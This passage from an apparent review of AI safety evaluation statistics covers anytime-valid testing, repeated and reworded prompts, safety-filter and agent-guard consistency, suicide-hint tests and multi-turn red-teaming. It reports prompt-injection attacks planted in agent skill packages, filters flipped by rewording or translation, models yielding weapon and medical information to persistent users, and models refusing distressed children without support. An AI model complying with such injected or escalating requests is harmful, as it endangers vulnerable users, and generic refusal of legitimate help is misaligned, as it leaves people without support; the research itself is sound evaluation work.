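A tester who wants to be able to stop at any time can treat the test as a series of bets, a method that *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains for general readers. Suppose the developer hopes to show that the failure rate is below 0.3%. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against the possibility that the rate is 0.3% or more. Each clean run multiplies the gambler's money by (1 − *q*)/(1 − 0.003), and each failure multiplies it by *q*/0.003, where *q* is a rate below 0.3% that the developer chooses beforehand. On average, the gambler breaks even if the true rate is exactly 0.3% and loses money if it is higher.

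A gambler who starts with £1 and plays fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So if the money reaches £20, the developer can stop and claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, however often anyone looked at the results. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the general version, in which the target is 1/α for an error rate of α.

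If the developer sets *q* to zero, one failure loses the gambler everything, and 998 clean runs in a row bring the money to £20, which is the rule of three again. If *q* is 0.15%, a failure only halves the money, but reaching £20 takes about 2,000 clean runs, twice as many as before, plus about 460 more for each failure.

Some methods of this kind are much too weak for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general formula to limit the per-query risk, and the limit is valid however many replies the tester collects. After 1,000 clean replies, the upper limit is 5.5%, and lowering it to 0.3% takes about 370,000. The formula is this weak because it allows for the variation in results at failure rates near 50%, where they vary most, even though they vary much less when failures are rare.

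Newer methods also let the tester choose what to test as testing proceeds. *CELEUS* (2026) selects the most informative samples first, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets the auditor change the sampling plan in response to earlier results. Both use versions of the betting argument.

### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose the developer in the running example wanted to show that its assistant would fail at most once in its 10 million daily conversations. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30 million clean tests.

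Engineers met this problem long before language models. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that testing alone cannot establish such a rate for complex software. They imagine an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for *t* hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. To have even a 50:50 chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore first watch a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

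If all failure rates seem equally likely before testing, then after 1,000 clean tests the chance that the next 10 million conversations will all be clean is only about 1 in 10,000.

Winkler and colleagues object that nobody testing the radiologists' dye would start out so ignorant. Before the trial, analysts could reasonably have expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and very unlikely to be more than five times as risky. Combining that expectation with the 167 clean results lowers the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. They argue that analysts should be candid about what they already know, and that ignoring it to seem cautious can lead to worse decisions.

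The main question is whether the prior belief deserves so much weight. In the dye example, the conclusion comes mostly from that belief, which rests on the new dye being like the old one. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software developers can usually justify such a belief. They give the example of a program that must typically run for a million hours without failing and has run for a thousand. To conclude that it meets the requirement, the observer must have thought before the test that it had almost a 50:50 chance of lasting a million hours, so the test added very little.

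A good record does not justify much confidence either. If a company's method has produced *n* safe products out of *n*, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product is safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a record can mislead. Hundreds of millions of people had used the previous version, but the new one behaved differently.

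Better tests can help more than a longer record of clean results. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean responses to shift the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor. But the red-teaming calculation requires success rates measured on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report them. Other methods try to estimate how often a rare failure happens without waiting for it, by steering the sampling towards dangerous conversations or extrapolating from near misses.

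In a later article, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever meant to set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can prove depends on the system and the budget, and cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. When testing is cheap, they write, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that marks the results is reliable. For a language model, that program is usually the judge, so a developer that could afford 30 million test conversations would still depend on the judge to detect the few bad ones.

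It may be more practical to add a second safeguard than to require such a low failure rate from the model alone. Littlewood and Strigini note that British nuclear guidelines did not let engineers assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant also needed separate protection. A developer could add a monitor that misses 1% of harmful conversations. If the monitor's misses were unrelated to the model's failures, the 500 daily failures in the running example would fall to 5. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the monitor missed half of the conversations in which the model fails, 250 failures a day would still get through.

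## Experiments with repeated, reworded and indirect prompts

The calculations in the last section depend on how much a model's risk varies between runs and between prompts. Researchers have measured this variation one factor at a time, by repeating a prompt exactly, rewording it, or having the user hint at something instead of saying it.

### Repeating the same prompt

Larsen's experiment, mentioned earlier because its judges disagreed, tested four small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Larsen ran the 876 harmful prompts on each model at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature. A seed is a number that determines the software's random draws, so a new seed usually gives a new reply. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

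The label differed between seeds on an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Across all twenty runs of each prompt, the label changed on 24.9% of prompts, but on only 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, so many of the changes were mild. Labels were by far the least stable for requests involving copyright, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether granting them does harm. The 15 prompts about self-harm nearly always got the same label. Although labels varied more at temperature 1, the models fully complied least often at that setting, perhaps because their replies were less coherent.

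Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but for nine of those prompts the judge did not give all five the same label.

Larsen also calculated how often a single run disagreed with the majority of runs on the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on about 7.5% of prompts when the majority was taken over the twenty runs. When it was taken over the five runs at a single temperature, the figure was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends at least three runs per prompt when temperatures vary, and more for important decisions.

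For intermittent failures, though, the majority result is the wrong standard. If a model refuses a dangerous request nineteen times and grants it once, a majority vote over the twenty runs gives the label "refusal" and treats the run that exposed the failure as a mistake. It is better to report the failure count, 1 in 20.

Twenty runs are also too few to find rare failures reliably. A prompt that fails on 1% of runs has only an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20. Larsen's results are therefore mostly about borderline prompts, where a model's behavior often varies between runs.

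Broadwater used more runs in a method called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), named after the engineering practice of stressing equipment to reveal its faults. In the main experiment, Broadwater gave four models, including GPT-4o, about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by collecting three replies per prompt at temperature 0. For the deeper test, Broadwater collected 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

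In the three-reply test, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. The deeper test found occasional failures on some of the prompts that had looked safe, and showed that failure rates could differ up to twofold between models with similar benchmark scores. Broadwater's failure rates include incoherent replies as well as harmful ones.

Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rises with the number of replies per prompt before levelling off, usually at 20 to 50 replies. If the replies are independent, as Broadwater assumes, running each prompt more times reveals more of the prompts that can fail, but the average failure rate stays the same. For example, if a prompt fails 5% of the time, three replies have a 14% chance of including a failure and 100 replies have a 99% chance, but the expected share of failed replies is 5% in both tests. The reported rise therefore doesn't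 imply that asking again makes a model more dangerous, or that small samples always make it look too safe.

### Why totals can stay the same when cases change

A test can give nearly the same score every time even when many individual results change between runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use "skills", packages of instructions and files that show an agent how to do a certain kind of task. The researchers planted harmful guidance in these packages and related files, and wrote a program for each case to check whether the agent had taken the unsafe action.

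Jin and colleagues ran 60 of the cases three times each, using GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex agent. The attacks succeeded 25 times in the first run, 25 in the second and 29 in the third. They conclude that their overall results are reasonably robust to chance, which seems fair for this agent.

But the two totals of 25 came from different sets of cases. The researchers divided the 60 cases evenly into six areas of risk. Between the first run and the second, the number of successful attacks rose by two in one area and four in another, stayed the same in a third, and fell by one, two and three in the others. So at least six cases went from safe to unsafe and at least six went the other way, which means at least a fifth of the cases changed.

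Chance alone could easily produce this pattern. If a case fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other cases, its result changes between two runs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and it contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total number of failures. Summed over all cases, the expected number of changed results is twice the variance of the total. If 12 results change, the variance is about 6, so the total has a standard deviation of only about 2.4. With a hundred times as many cases, we would expect 1,200 results to change, but the standard deviation would grow only tenfold, to about 24.

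A stable total can therefore be good enough for comparing two agents, even though a single run can miss cases that need repair. A developer who fixed only the 25 cases that failed in the first run would have left unfixed at least six that failed in the second.

### Rewording a request

In a paraphrase experiment, the researcher has to check that the new wording means the same as the original. If a request for dangerous instructions becomes a general question about the subject, a different reply is not evidence that the model is inconsistent. Asking the tested model to reword the prompts is also unwise, because it may refuse or soften the request.

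Zhou and colleagues made four new versions of each of 370 harmful requests. They paraphrased each request by using translation software to put it into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and then back into English, looking for a result that differed moderately from the original. They also translated each request into Chinese, made an English version with Chinese noun phrases, and used a language model to turn it into an indirect or hypothetical question. Claude classified 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as keeping the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions.

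On average, rewording made little difference. The researchers made 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the standard one, and only six differences were statistically significant. In five of those six, the reworded version got fewer unsafe replies. But different requests failed in different versions, so a larger share of requests failed in at least one version than in any single version.

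| Model | Unsafe in the standard wording | Unsafe in the worst single version | Unsafe in at least one of five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Five attempts might turn up more failures than one even if wording had no effect. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. DeepSeek's replies were nearly always worded differently, but for both models, none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe. This is good evidence that the wording caused the extra failures in those two models. Larsen found changes at temperature 0, but in smaller models, with three labels instead of two and some noise from the judge.

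Changes of meaning don't explain the result either. When Zhou and colleagues excluded versions that had lost the original intent, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. They also reworded 250 harmless prompts. Models answered the standard wording but refused at least one other version for 6% to 18% of these prompts, depending on the model. Rewording therefore seems to make models less predictable in general.

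*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' average choices when it paraphrased 262 questions about what to protect first, such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain. Two language models checked each paraphrase separately, and the researchers read 50 of them and found no changes in meaning. The result fits the small changes in averages that Zhou and colleagues found, but changes on individual questions could have cancelled out.

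### Rewording what a safety filter reads

Wording can also affect the filters that check a model's replies. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six of these filters, which score each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They had a small language model reword a set of replies and discard any rewording it classified as changing the meaning. A reply counted as "flipped" if at least one of its rewordings scored on the opposite side of 0.5 from the original.

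Among replies that a filter had originally scored 0.75 or higher, fewer than 1% flipped. Among those it had scored 0.25 or lower, between 36% and 75% flipped, depending on the filter. Nearly all replies in ordinary use are safe, so such a filter would look very consistent overall while being unreliable on the few unsafe replies it needs to catch.

The figures for unsafe replies are probably rough. Several are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the filters rated few replies as clearly unsafe. The same small model also wrote and approved the rewordings. It had done well on a standard test of sentence similarity, but it may have approved some rewordings that made a harmful reply milder, and in those cases a change in the filter's rating would have been correct.

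Pinneri and Louizos then trained the filters to give the same score to every ordinary paraphrase of a reply. The average flip rate fell for all six filters. But in tests with unfamiliar styles, including legal jargon and pirate talk, two of the larger filters flipped more often than before the training on replies they had rated clearly safe. One filter's rate rose from 19% to 27%.

Newer filters for agents were much steadier in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), which tested 19 "guards", models that approve or block each step an agent proposes. The researchers reworded the user's request in six ways and translated it into five languages, but kept the proposed step and the rest of the record identical. They also made a version that changed only the spacing, to measure how often a guard's verdict changed when the meaning had not.

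Among the general-purpose guards, rewording in English changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the change in spacing did. The effect was somewhat larger for the four models built specially to guard agents, averaging 1.3 to 3.5 points. Translation had a larger effect than rewording. One small guard's recall fell by 7.4 points when the request was in Amharic. In one extreme case, translating a single request into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%. The error rates of the strongest general models shifted by about one point at most.

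This does not necessarily contradict Pinneri and Louizos. They changed the text that the filter had to judge, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the request that gave it context. A guard could pass their test by ignoring the request, and at least one apparently did. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict with and without the request in all 3,660 comparisons. Rewording the request therefore would not change its verdict, but the result also suggests that the guard might miss a step that is dangerous only because of what the user has asked for.

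It is less clear how much the newest chat models have improved. Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generations. The strong guards in the later experiment suggest current models may be more consistent. But judging an agent's proposed step is a different task from deciding whether to answer a user, so the older flip-rate measurements still need repeating on current chat models.

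### When the user only hints

A paraphrase states the same request in different words. Indirect language requires the model to infer something the user has not said.

Sometimes the user implies a purpose. A woman might ask how to find a new home for her dog by Friday because she "won't be around" afterwards. She may be moving abroad or planning to kill herself. In other conversations, two facts are worrying only in combination. For example, a man might mention that his former girlfriend has blocked his number, and later ask what time the evening class at her gym finishes.

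Users also replace alarming words with innocent ones. In Singapore, for example, some young people call self-harm scars a "barcode". Switching to another language can have a similar effect if the model or its filter understands that language less well, as the Amharic results show.

The right reply to a hint is often unclear. Most people who need to rehome a dog are not in danger, and a chatbot that answered all of them with a crisis hotline would irritate them and not help much. A good reply may answer the question and gently ask what is going on.

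The best-known test of implied intent came from a Stanford-led team (Moore and colleagues, 2025). According to Futurism, the researchers told GPT-4o that they had just lost their job and then asked about tall bridges in New York City. GPT-4o gave a detailed list of bridges and missed the possible suicide risk.

One reply like this shows that a model can miss a hint. To measure how well the model uses the hint, a tester would ask the question about bridges many times with the sentence about the lost job and many times without it. If the replies were the same, the model would be ignoring that sentence. If they differed only on some runs, the failure would be intermittent. The tester would also need to try other hints, because a model might respond correctly to the bridge question and miss the hint about the woman with the dog.

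The company Rosebud later tested 22 models on the bridge question and four other crisis prompts. John Koetsier's *Fixing AI’s massive suicide problem* reports that every model failed at least once, but that Gemini 3 Preview later became the first to score 100%. The bridge result therefore no longer holds for every leading model, but this is weak evidence about how models handle hints in general. If we treat the five prompts as a random sample, a perfect score is still compatible with failure on up to 45% of similar prompts. The bridge question had also become famous by then, so developers may have trained their models on it or similar prompts.

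### RAND's 30 questions

A study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND used much more repetition. McBain and colleagues worked with psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to write 30 questions related to suicide and rate the risk of answering each. For example, a question about which US state has the highest suicide rate was low-risk, while questions about how to attempt suicide were high-risk.

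In October 2024, the team asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro every question 100 times each. The researchers sorted the 9,000 replies by whether they answered the question directly, as 404 Media reports. McBain told Fortune (2025) that he was "relatively pleasantly surprised" that the chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest questions. The chatbots' responses varied more on high-risk questions that were slightly less direct.

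Asking a question a hundred times gives us a lot of information about that exact question. If a model never answered it directly, the rule of three puts the chance of a direct answer at no more than about 3% for that wording and those settings. But 30 questions cover very few of the ways people write about suicide, and as the last section showed, repeating them more often would not make up for that. All three models are also two years old, so their scores are out of date, though the design remains useful for testing their successors.

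Counts of direct answers are also hard to interpret, because some direct answers may be appropriate. One medium-risk question came from a user who said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. A direct answer may be what that person needs, and a flat refusal could do harm.

### When refusing is the failure

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts related to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One judge recorded whether the model refused to engage. Another checked the reply for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving false information or agreeing with a harmful belief.

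Between 18% and 64% of each model's replies to posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts had at least one problem. The most common problem was inattention to what the person had disclosed. Most of the models almost never refused, so a benchmark that only counted refusals would have missed nearly all of these problems.

The researchers then kept the post the same and changed the instructions. Telling the models what the post was about, using labels such as loneliness or self-harm, made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. In another version, the researchers gave the models a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging the person's distress, checking for immediate danger and bringing in human help. This consistently reduced both refusals and problems.

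They also removed a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests from two of the models. The models refused less, but in several cases their replies became riskier. Recognising a suicidal user and refusing less do not seem to be enough, because the model must also be able to respond well. These results rely on one small model, GPT-5-nano, to judge both refusals and problems, so clinicians would need to check how well it identifies poor replies.

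### Newer tests of implied distress

In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 10,003 prompts that express distress indirectly, most of them from local sources in Singapore. They kept some forum posts nearly unchanged and had language models rewrite the rest as chat messages, search queries or answers on an intake form. Preserving the meaning was hard here too. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the rewrites and found that about 10% made the original distress seem more or less severe than it was.

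They gave 2,001 of the prompts to five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models provided emotional support at least 90% of the time when the reference answer called for it, but asked a clarifying question only 60% to 82% of the time when it called for one. This is a weakness because asking is often the best way to find out what a hint means. A judge looking for warmth could also easily pass a kind reply that never asks.

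The test also shows how much a score can depend on who sets the standard. Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases, and on average only about half of their labels overlapped. Tan and colleagues built an automated evaluator from each person's labels and used it to write reference answers for the whole test. Depending on which clinician's evaluator was used, between 37% and 78% of GPT 5.6 Terra's replies met every requirement. Part of this gap comes from differences in how many requirements a reply had to meet, and part may come from evaluator errors, since each evaluator learned from only 30 cases. The researchers do not present the scores as measures of clinical safety.

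Two tests with longer conversations had similar results. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six models with 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

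Newer models have made the older results on open encouragement of suicide out of date, but indirect hints remain a problem. OpenAI has changed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to ask for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide and self-harm.

### How often people write such prompts

These experiments hold everything else constant, so they can show that a seed, a wording or an added instruction changed the result. Their limitation is that the researchers chose the prompts. Tan and colleagues deliberately included extra examples of uncommon cases, which helps reveal weaknesses but makes the average score a poor estimate of ordinary performance. In mental health, safety tests rely mainly on small, simulated sets of prompts, and Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Simulations* that nobody knows how closely these resemble what real users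 write.

Suppose an experiment finds that a model misses a certain kind of hint 20% of the time. The service in the running example handles 10 million conversations a day, so the model would fail 2,000 times a day if one conversation in a thousand contained such a hint, but only twice a day if one in a million did. Both estimates assume that real hints are as easy to recognise as the ones in the experiment.

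## Experiments with long conversations and long tasks

The experiments in the last section used prompts written in advance. In a conversation, each message depends on the reply before it, so two runs that open with the same question can soon move to different topics. Researchers therefore have to control much more than the wording of one prompt to measure how a model behaves over many turns.

### Multi-turn red-teaming as a measurement

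Red-teamers usually just want to find a failure. To measure how often a model fails, they have to decide before they start who the user is and what that user wants, who will play the user, when the conversation ends, how to judge the replies, and how many times to repeat each conversation.

The rule for ending a conversation can by itself change the measured failure rate, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. A failure rate per conversation therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how long the conversations were.

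Human testers can notice something odd in a reply and follow it up, but they are slow and expensive, and no two will run the same test. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues add in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) that human testers may settle into stereotyped approaches that do not carry over to real conversations.

A script gives every model the same messages in the same order, which makes scores easy to compare. But the messages can't be adapted to what the model writes, so if it asks how old the user is, the next message won't answer the question.

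In an adaptive test, a language model plays the user and writes each message after reading the latest reply. This is practical to do thousands of times, and the conversations are more natural than scripted ones. However, no two models get quite the same test, and the result depends partly on how well the language model plays the user.

### Simulated users with mental health problems

Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, an adaptive test for conversations about mental health. Three psychiatrists on the team wrote 30 user profiles by pairing five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. Each user wanted the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief, offer reassurance, replace other people, approve a risky plan, play down symptoms or treat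 suffering as admirable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. The team told it to stay in character and try to bring about a safety failure, but not to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

Each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 in all. A conversation lasted at most ten turns, and ended sooner if the simulated user decided the chatbot had failed or the test was complete. The median length was eight turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation as a whole, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately. They gave scores from 1 to 10 on 13 measures related to mental health, including an overall rating for "concerning behavior".

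Ratings for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the user had mania or psychosis. Control users with the same aims but no vulnerability got significantly less concerning replies. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, while GPT-5 averaged 3.02 and Grok 4 did worst. All nine models are now more than a year old.

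The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the conversations by how their scores changed over time. In some, the risk stayed low. In others, it climbed gradually, jumped soon after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. These four types are useful descriptions, but they overlap. The best grouping scored only 0.32 on a scale where 0 means that the groups overlap and 1 means that they are clearly separate.

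The three repeats of each pairing usually gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.75, so one conversation is a fairly good guide to how a particular chatbot treats a particular user. But by the design-effect formula, the 810 conversations provide about as much information about average risk as 324 independent ones would.

### How well the judge agreed with doctors

To check the judge, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated 375 of the turns. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with each other's, so the judge agreed with a typical doctor at least as well as another doctor did.

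The doctors' ratings were so noisy that even a perfect judge could not have reached a correlation close to 1. If their errors were independent, a judge that always matched the doctors' underlying consensus would correlate with a single doctor at only √0.41, or 0.64. The actual judge's correlation of 0.49 was about three quarters of that.

The more serious problem is that the doctors rated one turn at a time, so their ratings cannot confirm that the judge recognises harm that builds up over several turns, which SIM-VAIL is meant to detect. The doctors may also have had little expertise in mental health, because seventeen did not report a specialty and none of the others was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study rated a third of the conversations as wholes and agreed with the judge more closely (0.73), but had also helped to design the test.

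The scores also depend on which model runs the test. When GPT-5 took over as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That is still a good score, but the researchers did not retest the other eight chatbots this way, so it is unclear how much the ranking would have changed.

### How kind replies can add up to harm

Suppose a man with OCD asks a chatbot whether he might have hit a cyclist on his way home without noticing. The chatbot tells him, kindly and correctly, that he would almost certainly have noticed. He feels better for ten minutes, then asks about a different street. Each answer is reasonable, but repeated reassurance can strengthen the habit of seeking it, which helps keep the disorder going. Similarly, a chatbot may be right to tell a depressed woman that she can skip dinner with friends and rest, but if it agrees every time she wants to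 cancel something, she may end up seeing nobody.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, but in their results the chatbots got the lowest ratings for concerning behaviour with users who had OCD and users who sought reassurance. The chatbots may have handled these users well, or the judge may have been too lenient with kind answers. The judge that scored single turns could not detect that the chatbot had already given the same reassurance four times.

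The researchers also tested whether changing one message could alter what followed. They took about 500 conversations in which a reply had scored 7 or more and found the first such reply in each. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's message just before that reply to be calmer and had the chatbot respond to both versions. Its replies to the calmer version were much less concerning.

In the other experiment, they left the user's message unchanged, replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning too. Over the next five turns, its scores averaged 0.41 points lower than in the original conversation, a real but small improvement on a ten-point scale. The benefit did not clearly fade over those turns. To use this method, a developer would also have to notice the bad reply in time, perhaps with a conversation-level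 classifier.

The researchers call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot cover everyone who might be at risk. But the simulated users were trying to cause failures, so real conversations could easily be safer on average. The researchers also tested the models without the safeguards and standing instructions that consumer products have. These can make a big difference, as Anthropic's standing instructions did for Fable 5.1.

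### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis tested much longer conversations. Their simulated user kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for information about building a weapon. They count every message as one step of "depth", so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
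|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for the sixth reply come from an experiment in which the conversation branched. The model wrote two replies to each message, and the simulated user wrote two responses to each reply, until there were 2,048 paths. The researchers repeated this ten times for each model and request. For the longer experiment, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request.

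On average, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply and to 31% by the fifty-first. Most of the drop came by the sixth reply, so a six-turn test would have revealed it.

These results come from only two requests and three models, which are free to download and small by current standards. As with RAND's 30 questions, thousands of repeats give precise results for those requests but little evidence about others. The number of paths also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because paths in the same tree share their early messages. In the branching experiment, each first-reply figure is based on only 20 replies, so a score of 100% is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

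A single classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply, and the researchers did not check its labels against those of people or other judges. Medical advice is especially hard to label because a reply with some general information and a recommendation to see a doctor could reasonably get either label. Each model also played the adversarial user in its own conversations. This stopped a more capable model from overpowering a weaker one, but a better simulated user might have produced worse results, or the same results sooner.

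### Tests with doctors' ethics and children's questions

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on Japanese medical ethics in 2,345 scripted three-turn conversations, based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Two model judges scored each reply from 1 to 10, where 10 was safest. The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

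Some leading commercial models barely declined. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. Several models trained specially for medicine fell below 4 by the third turn. Their small size does not fully explain this, because one medical model averaged 4.85 while the general-purpose model it was built from averaged 6.40.

The judges are better at comparing models than at judging single replies. Their scores for individual replies correlated at 0.64, but their average scores for the 22 models correlated at 0.975. Three people also scored 327 of the replies, and their combined scores correlated with the judges' at about 0.8.

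However, the fall over three turns does not show that the models weakened. In the researchers' example, the first message is an innocent academic question and the third asks for something plainly harmful. A model that answered each message exactly as it would in a new conversation could have produced the same decline.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, had a model play a child aged 7 to 11 in five-turn conversations. The scenarios covered subjects such as bullying, self-harm and online privacy. The researchers had to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, because it sometimes declined to play the child in sensitive scenarios. Three people rated 100 of the model's questions and judged 70% clearly childlike and 26% childlike with minor problems.

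The quality of the replies often declined over the five turns, mainly in weaker models. Telling the model the child's age improved its replies but did not significantly slow the decline. The main problem was that the models increasingly gave generic refusals and stopped offering emotional support, whereas in Salmani and Lewis's experiment it was a growing willingness to give harmful information. Refusing a frightened child without offering support is also a safety failure, but a judge that only checked for harmful content would probably record the change as an improvement.

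One of the study's headline figures exaggerates the decline. Arif and colleagues report "peak drops" of up to 0.959 points on a five-point scale, where the drop is the difference between the first score and the worst of the next four. The worst of four scores will usually be lower than the first even if quality only varies at random. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, for example, the average drop would be about 0.5 without any real decline. Their other measure, the average change per turn, does not have this problem, and it was close to zero for the stronger models. A single model judged all the replies, and the researchers did not calibrate its scores against experts' scores.

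### Ordinary tasks also suffer

The best-controlled evidence that conversation itself causes problems is about ability rather than safety. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising, and split each into pieces. One task is to work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then gives the details one message at a time.

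Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the model received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, performance was 95.1% of the original, so the new wording explains very little of the drop.

Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). In conversation, the good runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did on a given run depended much more on chance. They tended to guess an answer before they had all the information and then rely on it too much.

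In a further test, the user ended the conversation by repeating all the information in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the reminder. But it scored 90.9% when it received the same information without the earlier conversation. The final message contained everything it needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

Later studies disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lose ability. Adding a component that turns the user's messages into explicit instructions recovered much of the lost performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Some did worse as soon as the researchers reworded the question as a series of clues,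 while others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns.

The problem persists in newer models. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which tested models including GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy fell by up to about 30% when users added to or changed their requests mid-conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared conversations with matching single-turn requests and found that the loss can continue or deepen as a conversation gets longer. The loss isn't inevitable, since at least one model in the document study kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

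### Why safety scores fall as conversations go on

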